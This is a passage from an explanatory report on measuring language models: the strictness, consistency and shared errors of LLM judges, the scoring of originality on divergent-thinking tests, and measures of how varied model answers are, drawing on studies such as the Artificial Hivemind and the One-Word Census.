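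### Strict and lenient models

Language models differ in the same way as Ana and Ben. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Every model's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so the models looked similar by that measure. But Llama 3.3 70B gave scores that averaged 30 points above the human average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave scores that averaged 189 points below it. On a set of English essays marked by two trained human raters, the humans' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the models' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it.

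With a pass mark of 600, the strict model Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays even though their human scores were passes. Correcting its average with 100 human-scored essays cut this to 10%, but 16% of all essays then passed despite a failing human score.

If one judge grades two chatbots, a constant offset in its scores cancels out of the comparison, but not if the judge changes between the two gradings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 had. A laboratory that updated its judge between two tests could mistake such a drop for a decline in the model it was testing.

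Many-facet Rasch models estimate each judge's severity along with the quality of the answers. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies one to ratings of summaries. For any two neighbouring scores *c* and *c* + 1,

log(*P*(*c* + 1) / *P*(*c*)) = quality − severity − difficulty of the criterion − threshold for that step.

Suppose a judge is equally likely to give a summary a 3 or a 4. For a judge who is one unit stricter, the odds of giving a 4 rather than a 3 are e⁻¹, or about 0.37, which is a 27% chance if those are the only possible scores. Because the statistical model has a separate term for severity, researchers can compare summaries marked by different judges without treating those marked by the stricter judge as worse.

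The correction assumes that a judge is equally strict with good and bad work. In two of Sunkavalli's four sets of English essays, the models became stricter relative to the human raters as the essays got better. In a third set, they became more lenient. A single severity figure cannot correct either pattern. *Rating the Raters* (2026) argues that when data do not fit a Rasch model, researchers should treat the misfit as information about the raters, the items or the construct, rather than adjust the model until it fits.

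### Asking the same model again

Researchers can measure a model's stability by having it rate the same answer many times and calculating how well the ratings agree. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate responses to 5,000 prompts, with ten ratings of each response at a temperature of 0.7. Even the most stable judges gave their most frequent score only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least stable did so 40% to 50% of the time.

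Those lower figures indicate less consistency than they seem to. Over ten ratings, a judge that picked scores from 1 to 5 at random would match its own most frequent score about 38% of the time, because chance makes some scores come up more often than others. This chance baseline is lower on the ten-point scale that the study also used.

A stable score can also be uninformative. Several judges gave most responses high marks, and ties were common. In 50.1% of pairs, Llama 3 70B gave the higher score on the five-point scale to the response that GPT-4 preferred. In another 42.5%, it gave both responses the same score.

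Girrbach and colleagues suggest replacing the single sampled score with an average weighted by the model's probabilities. If a model gives a 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 8, its score is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.4. The result is the same every time, and it breaks many ties. But the method of calculation guarantees this repeatability, so it isn't evidence that 7.4 is the right score.

Averaging repeated ratings raises reliability in the same way. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found an intraclass correlation of 0.58 for single ratings by GPT-4o mini across 50 trials. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.99 for the average of 50 such ratings. Such high reliability does not rule out a consistent bias, and the same is true of Sawicki and colleagues' ten runs on poems.

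Generalizability theory can separate these sources of variation by dividing measurement error among raters, tasks and occasions (*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, 2025). Sunkavalli applied the theory to the Brazilian essays, with each model scoring every essay three times.

| Source of variation | Share of total variance |
|---|---|
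| Differences between essays, including their topics | 60.2% |
| Some models are stricter overall | 16.7% |
| Models disagree about particular essays | 14.3% |
| The same model gives a different score when asked again | 7.8% |
| Some models are stricter on particular topics | 1.0% |

Repeating a model's ratings reduces only the 7.8% of variance that comes from the model rating the same essay differently each time. If the differences between essays count as the signal, one rating by one model has an absolute reliability of 0.60. Ten ratings by the same model raise it to 0.65, while one rating from each of ten models raises it to 0.94. So a researcher who can collect ten ratings per essay should apparently get them from ten different models.

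The 0.94 is too high, though. If all the models overrate essays with long words, the calculation counts the extra marks they share as differences between essays. The human scores are a check from outside the panel, and no model's correlation with them was above 0.56. Errors in the human scores account for part of that gap. But two trained raters marked every English essay, and in three of the four English sets, one rater's scores were closer to the other's than even the best model's average of three ratings was.

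### Panels of models that share errors

Pooling works best when judges make different mistakes. If each of *k* judges has errors with variance *v*, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is *ρ*, then the error in their average score has variance

*v*(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) / *k*.

With independent judges it would be *v* / *k*. The panel is therefore worth only

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

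independent judges, a number that researchers call the effective sample size or effective votes.

The formula for the effective number of judges has the same denominator as the Spearman–Brown formula, except that it uses the correlation between the judges' errors in place of the reliability of one judge's ratings. When researchers estimate that reliability from how well the judges agree, they count everything the judges share, including errors, as quality. If the judges begin to share more errors, their ratings will agree more closely and alpha will rise, but the effective number of judges will fall.

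Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority answer of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

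Some of those "errors" may be defensible readings that most people did not choose. But the nine models together gave only as much information as 2.7 independent judges would, even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

More accurate judges can share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on pairs of replies in which one was known to be better. Five small open-weight models, each with two different prompts, made ten judges whose errors correlated at 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better reply in 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The correlation barely changed when the researchers adjusted for difficulty, as measured by the small models' errors. This suggests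 that it did not arise mainly from the strong models getting the easy pairs right and failing together on the hard ones.

How to make a panel's judges more independent is less clear. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, found that 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, which suggests that using models from several companies would help. Kohli found a much smaller difference between same-family and cross-family pairs, and the three most correlated pairs were all cross-family. Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, which raised the panel's equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

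But effective votes do not measure accuracy. That mixed panel picked the better reply 91.5% of the time by majority vote, while a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. Three good judges that share some errors can beat a more varied panel with weaker members. Results conflict on whether a panel beats its best member. It did in *SynthAVE*, but Kohli's panel did no better than the best single judge on any of the main tests.

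Shared errors matter most when a researcher counts each vote as separate evidence. Suppose ten judges each compare two chatbots on 100 prompts. That gives 1,000 votes on only 100 prompts, and the judges may all misread the same ones. In one such example from Hossain and colleagues, treating the votes as 1,000 separate observations gave a test statistic of 2.03, just above the usual threshold of 1.96 for a significant difference. Counting each prompt once gave 1.52. In up to 28% of their comparisons, the difference was significant only when each vote was counted separately.

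All these studies measured errors against an accepted answer. Kohli notes that correlations may differ for open-ended writing. To calculate an effective number of judges for metaphors about time, researchers would first need a standard for deciding which ratings are errors.

### Perfect agreement about length

In an invented example, three language models rate four replies to the friend who was served the bad dinner. Each model gives one point for every 40 words, though nobody asked it to. A person reads the replies carefully and scores how useful they are.

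| Reply | Words | Score from each model | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind sentence about the meal and a tip for next time | 40 | 1 | 4 |
| General remarks about honesty | 80 | 2 | 2 |
| Two suggestions with some repetition | 120 | 3 | 3 |
| A long essay on friendship that never mentions the meal | 160 | 4 | 1 |

The models agree perfectly. Alpha, both intraclass correlations and kappa are 1, and the scores are identical if the researcher runs the models again. But the scores have a correlation of −0.8 with usefulness. Adding 100 more models that score the same way would not change any of these numbers. If the usefulness scores are right, the models' errors are perfectly correlated, so the panel provides no more information than one judge.

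To find the problem, the researcher has to change the replies instead of the number of judges. For example, she could pad the 40-word reply to 160 words without adding advice and have the models rate it again. If its score rises from 1 to 4, length is driving the ratings. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures this preference for longer answers separately from judges' accuracy and from the correlation of their errors.

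## Scoring originality: what divergent-thinking tests measure

Researchers can score some open-ended tasks partly by counting. In the alternate uses task, each person's list of uses for a brick or another object gets four scores, which Ellis Paul Torrance made popular through his tests of creative thinking:

- Fluency is the number of relevant ideas.
- Flexibility is the number of different categories the ideas fall into.
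- Originality is how rare or unusual the ideas are.
- Elaboration is the amount of detail.

### Scoring a list by hand

Suppose Carla lists five uses for a brick, and she is one of 200 people who took the test. The figures are invented.

| Carla's use | Category | Added details | People who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a wall | Building | 0 | 150 |
| Pave a path | Building | 0 | 60 |
| Hold a door open | Weight | 0 | 90 |
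| Hold down a blanket on a windy beach | Weight | 2 | 8 |
| Grind it up to make red paint | Raw material | 1 | 1 |

Carla's fluency is 5, her flexibility 3 and her elaboration 3. The flexibility score depends on how broad the categories are. *The impact of binaural beats on creativity* puts folding a newspaper into a hat and using it for origami in one category, and writing a note on it in another. A researcher who counted indoor and outdoor weights as separate categories would give Carla a 4 for flexibility.

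The oldest rule for originality gives one point for each idea that nobody else had, so Carla gets one point for the paint. *Scoring of Divergent Thinking Tests* recommends a fixed cut-off instead, such as 5% or 1% of the sample. Only 4% of people thought of the blanket, so it also earns a point at a 5% cut-off but not at 1%.

### Why rarity is a fragile measure

Whether an idea is unique in a sample depends on how many people took the test. Suppose one person in 100 would think of making paint from a brick. If Carla takes the test with 19 others, the chance that none of them has the same idea is 0.99¹⁹, or 83%. If another 200 people join, it falls to 0.99²¹⁹, or 11%. Silvia, Martin and Nusbaum (2009), in *A snapshot of creativity*, object to uniqueness scoring because a larger sample makes everyone look less creative. A fixed percentage cut-off helps, but it needs a large sample. In a sample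 of 50, an idea that only one person had still has a rate of 2%, so no idea can pass a 1% cut-off.

Uniqueness scores also rise with the number of answers, because each extra idea is another chance to be unique. If one idea in ten is unique, a person with 30 ideas earns three points and a person with ten earns one. Uniqueness and fluency correlated at 0.89 in data from the 1965 study that established the method, and typically at 0.88 in the large sample used to set norms for the Torrance tests, so the two scores measured almost the same thing. Dividing by the number of ideas removes this advantage but rewards people for leaving out their common ideas. Carla would score 1 out of 5 for her full list, but 1 out of 1 if she had written down only the paint.

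Uniqueness scoring also requires many small decisions, such as whether "brick walkway" and "brick path" are the same idea. And it can reward gibberish, since an incomprehensible answer is usually unique.

### Rating the ideas and the "top two"

The alternative is to have people rate each idea. *Creativity and Cognitive Skills among Millennials*, for example, averages three raters' scores across all the uses for a pen that a participant listed. A longer list does not automatically raise the average, and an idea's rating does not change when more people take the test.

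In 2008 Silvia and co-workers introduced "top-two" scoring, which uses only the ideas that people consider their best. In their study, 226 students had three minutes to list uses for a brick and another three minutes to list uses for a knife, then circled their two best answers to each. Three raters scored every answer from 1 to 5, looking for ideas that were uncommon, clever and remote from the obvious. The answers were in alphabetical order, so the raters could not tell who had written an answer or whether its writer had circled it.

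Top-two scoring took 9,672 ratings. In the 2009 paper, Silvia and colleagues compared it with a "snapshot" method, in which raters give one score to a whole list. The snapshot method needed only 1,356 ratings. Personality traits explained 48.3% of the variation in top-two scores but 15.5% in snapshot scores. With both methods, students who were more open to experience scored higher, as earlier creativity research would predict, so top-two scoring seems to have captured more of what the researchers wanted to measure.

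Top-two scoring does not completely remove the advantage of a long list. Suppose each idea has a 5% chance of being excellent. Someone with 16 ideas has a 56% chance of at least one excellent idea to circle, and someone with 44 has a 90% chance. The score also depends on whether people recognise their best ideas.

In a reply to the 2008 article, the psychologist John Baer argued that better scoring would not fix these tests. He had used the consensual assessment technique on many kinds of work and found that creativity ratings for one kind correlated little with ratings for another. If there is no general creative ability, we can't infer much about the creativity of someone's poems from how well they think of uses for a brick. The evidence that the alternate uses test predicts achievement is also weak. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone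 and colleagues, 2026) cites meta-analyses in which scores correlated with people's self-reported creative achievements at only 0.17 to 0.22, which means they account for at most about 5% of the variation in those achievements.

### Distance between words

Rating thousands of ideas is slow, so researchers looked for a score that a computer could calculate. Semantic distance relies on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program learns from large amounts of text. Words that occur in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two words is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

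distance(*a*, *b*) = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Let "brick" be (4, 3), "wall" (3, 4) and "paint" (0, 5), so that each vector has length 5. For "brick" and "wall", the cosine is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 25 = 0.96 and the distance is 0.04. For "brick" and "paint", the cosine is (4 × 0 + 3 × 5) / 25 = 0.60 and the distance is 0.40, so "paint" counts as the more original use.

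The method also works for phrases. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of using a shovel to fling tennis balls for a dog. The angle between the object and the use is 68 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.37, so the distance is 0.63.

Unlike rarity, semantic distance does not change when more people take the test, but it does depend on which vectors the researcher uses. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *S-DAT*, warn that with older kinds of vector, length alone raises an answer's score.

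### The Divergent Association Task

In the Divergent Association Task, people name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, instead of responding to an object. *Optimally sequencing semantic search predicts creativity* describes the scoring. A program takes the first seven valid words and calculates the distance between each pair, which gives 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 distances. The score is the average distance multiplied by 100, so an average of 0.78 gives a score of 78.

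The test takes little time and needs no raters, which made it popular for comparing people with language models. But a respondent can do very well without any creativity. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, drew nouns at random from a dictionary database. They scored responses with a newer kind of vector and found that no family of language models scored higher than the random nouns at any temperature they tested. Most families also did better when the prompt told them to maximise their score on the test. A simple algorithm by Schapiro and colleagues, which picks words by the distances between them, scored 94.1, compared with averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models.

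Despite these results, the test may be useful for comparing models. Schapiro and colleagues gave it to 55 models and compared the scores with three creative writing benchmarks. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.76, and from 0.39 to 0.68 after the researchers removed the part of the writing scores that general ability could predict. Language models had judged the writing in two of the three benchmarks, so some of the correlation may reflect how those models score writing. A simple algorithm can beat a model's score on the test, but the score may still be informative if the model does not use such an algorithm. It could stop being informative if developers began to train their models on the test.

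### Why usefulness needs its own score

A high semantic distance can come from an original idea or from nonsense. "Use the brick as a quasar" combines two very distant words, but the formula doesn't check whether a brick could be used that way. In the Divergent Association Task, random words are valid answers because the instructions ask only for words that differ from each other.

Nakajima and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a cue word. The ten nouns must differ from each other but all relate to the cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave words such as "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". A model qualifies if its words are, on average, significantly closer to the cues than random words are. Its score is then the average distance between its words.

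By this measure, smaller models often looked more creative than advanced ones. But every model met the relevance requirement, so it had no effect on the ranking. A model that meets the requirement can score higher by choosing words further from the cue, and the smaller models' words were less relevant. The ranking may therefore still reward some of the irrelevance that the new version was meant to exclude.

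Asking people to rate usefulness separately is more direct. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), raters judged models' alternate uses for originality, surprise and utility, with ten ratings for each answer. Separate scores can favour different groups, which a single average could hide. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, list an early comparison of GPT-3 with 42 psychology students, in which the students' uses were more original and the model's were more useful.

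### Scorers trained on human ratings

Newer scorers learn from answers that people have already rated. The best known, Ocsai, is a version of GPT-3 trained on 27,217 rated answers to the alternate uses task. Its scores for human answers reportedly correlated with people's ratings at up to 0.81, compared with 0.20 for semantic distance. A similar scorer, CLAUS, was trained on 136,621 answers in 12 languages.

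Such a scorer predicts the scores the original raters would have given, and it may learn their habits as well as their judgement. If the raters tended to give detailed answers higher marks, the scorer will too. The training examples were also mostly written by people, so it is uncertain how well the correlation holds for a language model's answers.

### Do automatic scorers favour machine-written ideas?

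People often answer the alternate uses task in a few words, while models tend to explain their answers. A model might suggest turning a shoe into a portable Zen garden, then describe how to fill it with sand, add pebbles and make a rake from toothpicks. If this scores higher than a person's answer of "plant pot", the scorer may have rewarded the idea or the extra detail.

An April 2026 study by Domanti and colleagues tried to separate the two. It used 4,813 Italian answers for a fork and a shoe, from 81 psychology students and 81 separate chats with ChatGPT-4o. Two trained raters scored each answer's originality without knowing who wrote it. Ocsai, CLAUS and ChatGPT-4o then scored the same answers. Finally, the researchers cut each answer down to its core idea, such as "portable Zen garden", and had the three automatic scorers rate the shortened versions.

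The human raters placed ChatGPT-4o between the more creative and the less creative half of the students. All three automatic scorers rated its full answers above those of both halves. When given only the core ideas, all three rated the more creative students highest, although for Ocsai the difference just missed statistical significance. Domanti and colleagues conclude that the preference for machine-written answers disappears after controlling for elaboration.

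That conclusion depends on comparing the model with the better half of the students. Each scorer's own marks determined which students were in that half, so the comparison favours the students. If the two halves gave about the same number of answers, the published averages allow a rough comparison with all the students. A positive difference means the scorer rated the model higher, on a five-point scale.

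| Scorer | Model's lead, full answers | Model's lead, core ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | −0.05 | Not rated |
| Ocsai | +0.21 | +0.14 |
| CLAUS | +0.29 | About 0 |
| ChatGPT-4o | +0.77 | −0.35 |

By this calculation, detail explains all of the lead CLAUS gave the model, but only about a third of the lead Ocsai gave it. An earlier study cited by Domanti and colleagues also found that Ocsai scored models' ideas higher than people's after trimming. ChatGPT-4o was the only scorer rating its own answers, and its preference for them reversed after trimming. Its original preference seems to have depended more on the answers' detail than on their ideas.

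The missing entry in the table means that nobody knows how people would have rated the trimmed ideas. Trimming can also remove what made an idea original. One student suggested using a fork as a bridge for ants in an anthill, and a scorer given only "bridge" would have no information about the ants.

The same data suggest that Ocsai's correlation of 0.81 does not hold for mixed sets of answers. Its scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.59 for the students' answers and at 0.28 for all answers together. These correlations may be lower partly because the raters gave 94% of the answers a 2, which left little variation to predict.

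An older study, *Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?* (Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues, 2024), had four models write 300 uses for five objects and then score all of them. The models' scores agreed closely, with average rank correlations above 0.7, and no model favoured its own answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave its own most creative uses an average of 4.8 out of 5, and the other three models gave those uses between 4.6 and 5.0.

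The prompts asked for uses five words long, so the models had little chance to gain points by adding detail, which makes the result compatible with the later one. The study is weaker evidence that the scores were right. Its reference ranking placed uses from more demanding prompts higher, but no human raters checked whether those uses were more creative. One use labelled "highly creative" for a cotton swab was making surgical sutures.

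### What survives when the respondent is a language model

A researcher can learn almost nothing about a language model from its fluency score. In Domanti and colleagues' data, ChatGPT-4o gave an average of 43.8 uses for the two objects, and the students gave 15.6. But the students had three minutes per object, and a user can ask a model for 400 uses. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, reject both fluency and elaboration because a user can easily change how many ideas a model gives and how long they are.

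Researchers can hold fluency and elaboration constant. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) matched each of 481 human lists of uses for a brick or a knife with a GPT-5-mini list that had the same number of uses. A word limit would do the same for elaboration. Flexibility is still informative under these conditions, because a model that must give exactly seven uses cannot cover more categories by listing more uses.

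Originality is harder to measure reliably, because the model may have seen the test. Researchers have asked people to list uses for a brick for decades, and many of the answers are online. Schapiro and colleagues note evidence that material from the alternate uses task has leaked into training data. If a model repeats a clever use from a published study, a rater who has not read the study will think it is original. People can repeat other people's ideas too, but they have read far less. Using an unfamiliar object makes copying less likely, though the model may still adapt a use it has seen for something similar.

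Whether a model's idea is rare also depends on whose answers it is compared with. Suppose one of 200 people suggests grinding a brick into paint, but a model suggests it in 150 of 200 separate chats. The idea has a frequency of 0.5% among people, 75% among the model's answers and 38% in the two groups combined, so it is original by the first standard but a cliché by the second. Similarly, on the Divergent Association Task, GPT-5.4 had the highest average score of the models that Schapiro and colleagues tested, but it included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. For one person who wants an unusual idea, rarity among people may be the right standard. For a company that expects a million customers to ask the same question, how often the model repeats an idea matters more, and so does any similarity between its answers and those of other models.

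### A current attempt: separating variety from success

The framework that Tan and colleagues published in June 2026 gives models tasks that have a goal. In one problem set, MacGyver, the model has to solve a practical problem with everyday objects, so a judge can assess whether the solution would work. The framework measures the variety of the model's ideas separately from their success.

For variety, the model proposes ten possible next steps at each stage of a solution. A program groups the steps that mean the same thing and adds up the probability *P*(*c*) that the model gives to each group *c*. It then calculates the semantic entropy:

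*H* = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*).

If all ten proposals mean the same thing, *H* is 0. If they form two equally likely groups, *H* is ln 2, or 0.69. If all ten differ and are equally likely, *H* is ln 10, or 2.30. Rewording a proposal does not raise the score. On 50 problems, semantic entropy matched people's judgements of which model had the broader ideas more closely than older measures did (kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.49 for the next best).

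To score success, a group of language-model agents discusses whether the finished solution is feasible, safe and effective. On 50 solutions, the group's verdicts matched the majority of five human annotators 84.7% of the time, about as often as the individual annotators did.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Effectiveness | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 2.19 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 2.08 | 0.21 | 0.63 |

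Vicuna 7B, a small, old model, produced slightly more varied ideas than GPT-4o, but almost none of its solutions were effective. A test of variety alone would have ranked it first. The entropy scores are also close to the maximum of 2.30, which makes it hard to tell models apart.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may reject a workable solution because it is unfamiliar, so the most original ideas could lose marks.

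Semantic entropy compares a model's proposals only with each other, so it needs no reference population but cannot show that an idea is rare. A model could propose ten very different uses for a brick and score close to the maximum, even if every other model proposes the same ten.

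## Measuring variety across many answers

Each grade depends on only one answer, so grades do not show whether a model keeps repeating itself. Measuring variety requires comparing a model's answers with one another. Choosing models by their average grade can also favour repetition. If a model gives answer *a* with probability *p*(*a*) and the judge gives that answer *g*(*a*) points, the average grade is Σ *p*(*a*) *g*(*a*), which is highest when the model always gives the top-scoring answer.

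### Average similarity and the effective number of answers

One way to compare answers uses embeddings, which are like word vectors but represent whole passages. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. For *n* answers with embeddings *e*₁ to *e*ₙ,

average pairwise similarity = Σ cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ) / (*n*(*n* − 1) / 2),

where the sum covers every pair once. Fifty answers make 1,225 pairs.

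Suppose a model writes ten metaphors about time. Eight compare it to a river, one to a thief and one to a weaver. Each pair of river metaphors has a similarity of 0.85, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.70. Of the 45 pairs, 28 contain two river metaphors, so the average similarity is (28 × 0.85 + 17 × 0.70) / 45 ≈ 0.79. Ten river metaphors with slightly more varied wording could have the same average, so average similarity does not show how many different ideas the answers contain.

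The effective number of answers does count ideas. It converts Shannon entropy, which Tan and colleagues used to measure variety, into a number of ideas. If *p* is each idea's share of the answers,

effective number = exp(*H*), where *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*.

For shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, *H* is 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.230 = 0.639, and exp(0.639) is about 1.9. The ten metaphors contain three ideas, but they are only about as varied as a set with 1.9 equally common ideas.

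Some researchers use 1 / Σ*p*² instead, which gives less weight to rare answers. Σ*p*² is the chance that two answers drawn at random express the same idea.

| Shares of each idea | exp(*H*) | 1 / Σ*p*² |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 50%, 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 3.0 | 3.0 |

An effective number near 2 can result from two equally common ideas, or from one dominant idea and a few rare ones. Also reporting the share of the most common answer distinguishes these cases. The effective number cannot exceed the number of answers collected, so a study with eight answers per request will miss rare ideas that a study with 50 might find.

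Nonsensical answers can raise both average dissimilarity and the effective number. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, therefore calculate exp(*H*) among valid answers only, divide it by the number of possible valid answers, and report separately how often the model's answers are valid. Their examples include GPT-5.5 repeatedly answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. Raising the temperature is a poor remedy for this repetition because many acceptable words rank low, among unacceptable ones, so the extra randomness brings in both.

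Measuring variety also requires deciding which answers count as the same. Jain and colleagues had 11 people judge whether the two answers in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different, then compared automatic measures with the majority view. Measures based on shared vocabulary correlated with the majority view at 0.63, and embeddings at 0.78. Language-model judges reached 0.90 to 0.94 when told what sort of difference mattered for the task. For creative writing, they had no consistent advantage, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.87 against 0.79 for embeddings. Only 15 pairs were creative writing, and people agreed with one another less on those.

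### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang and colleagues measured average pairwise similarity on 100 queries from Infinity-Chat. They report detailed results for 25 models, each of which answered every query 50 times at settings that allow considerable randomness. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a query had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to different queries typically had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2.

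Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models' answers to the same query ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to describe an iPhone case. Two Qwen models produced the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

Jiang and colleagues called this pattern an "Artificial Hivemind" and warned that exposure to such similar text could narrow how people think. The study collected human ratings for a separate question about judges, but no human answers to the same queries. A two-dimensional plot of 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time showed a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

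Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated queries are too weak a baseline. An answer about a new religion and an answer about oxygen in the air share no topic, so any two relevant answers to the same query will look similar by comparison. A fairer baseline is two answers to the same query that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor.

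The researchers found such pairs among answers from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. A clustering program grouped the answers to 50 queries by their embeddings. For 15 queries, Claude Fable 5 also labelled the main idea of 100 answers per query, using only the text.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different queries | 0.11 | 0.05% |
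| Same query, different ideas according to Claude | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same query, different ideas according to the clustering program | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same query, any two answers from one model | Not given | 61% |

The last row comes from Jiang and colleagues' test of min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. Pairs of answers from one model exceeded a similarity of 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some homogeneity remains under this stricter comparison. But a similarity of 0.8 is much weaker evidence of a repeated idea than the comparison with unrelated queries suggests.

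The stricter comparison could also hide some homogeneity. Its pairs come from language models, so if models share a way of writing about a given topic, even answers with different ideas will be more similar. Schaeffer and colleagues found that shared style had almost no effect on the similarity of answers on unrelated topics, but they could not test its effect within a topic without human answers.

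### What the river metaphors show

Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 answers containing metaphors for time, 50 from each of 15 newer models. Claude Fable 5 labelled what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Many other comparisons appeared less often. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors.

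These lists of metaphors greatly raised the effective number. It was 6.23 when every comparison was counted, but only 1.86 for the 617 answers that gave one metaphor, 85.1% of which used the river. A user who receives a list of five metaphors does get more choice, but five models wrote most of the lists, so the higher figure is a poor guide to the variety that users of the other ten models would see.

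Time was also a favourable example for the hivemind claim, because it had the highest average similarity within models of the 12 topics the researchers chose in advance. The river appeared in 90.2% of the 43 models' original answers and weaving in only 3.3%, so the smaller group in the plot was not a second major idea.

Jiang and colleagues have shown that models often give very similar answers to the same query, both when one model is asked repeatedly and when models from different companies are compared. Schaeffer and colleagues have shown that much of the measured similarity can come from answering the same query. They also confirm that the river is the dominant metaphor for time, and show that the many other metaphors are rare. The current text of Jiang and colleagues' study is more cautious than the wording Schaeffer and colleagues criticise. In it, Jiang and colleagues describe two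 visible regions in a plot and state that unrelated queries are not a matched baseline.

Neither study shows that models are less varied than people on these queries. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, and people might choose it as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried collecting human answers to three prompts online, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they left them out.

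### The one-word census

Asking for a single word removes the need for embeddings or a judge. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave models requests such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The first version, in July 2026, covered 44 models and 31 requests. The October version covers 105 models and 96 requests, with eight attempts at each. A program merges plurals and spelling variants, then checks whether the words match.

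"Oak" made up 95% of answers for trees, "hammer" 95% for tools and "rose" 92% for flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80% of answers. Virtues were at the other extreme, where the top answer, "honesty", made up only 23%. When asked simply to pick a word, models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. "Oak" had about the same share when models could write freely, so the one-word instruction did not cause the convergence on trees. The instruction did matter for painters, where the most common answer changed from Picasso to Van Gogh.

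Parikh also scored each model by how unusual its answers were. An answer that makes up a share *s* of the other models' answers scores −log₂ *s* bits, with a small correction for words that no other model gave. An answer given half the time scores 1 bit, and one given once in 64 times scores 6. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average, at 1.00, and Phi-4 the highest, at 5.30. Part of Phi-4's high score came from mistakes, such as giving "barometer" as a type of weather. In a sample of 22 of its answers that no other model gave, 15 were valid.

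Unlike the metaphor studies, the census compares models with people, although imperfectly. For 20 categories, Parikh used published records of the first example that American students gave in about 2004. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of these categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Only 31% of students gave "oak" first, for example. The clearest exception was countries, where 66% of students named the United States, which models almost never did.

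Pooling eight attempts from each model combines two effects: a model repeating itself and different models giving the same answer. Parikh therefore also counted each model once, using its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with full human data. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

Parikh does not present this as a matched experiment. The students listed as many examples as they could, while each model had to give one word. But the students were a narrow group, and people of different ages and countries would probably have given more varied answers. The result is good evidence that models converge on familiar examples more than people do. It is weaker evidence about stories or plans, where two answers can begin with the same idea and develop it differently.

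### Human and AI answers compared

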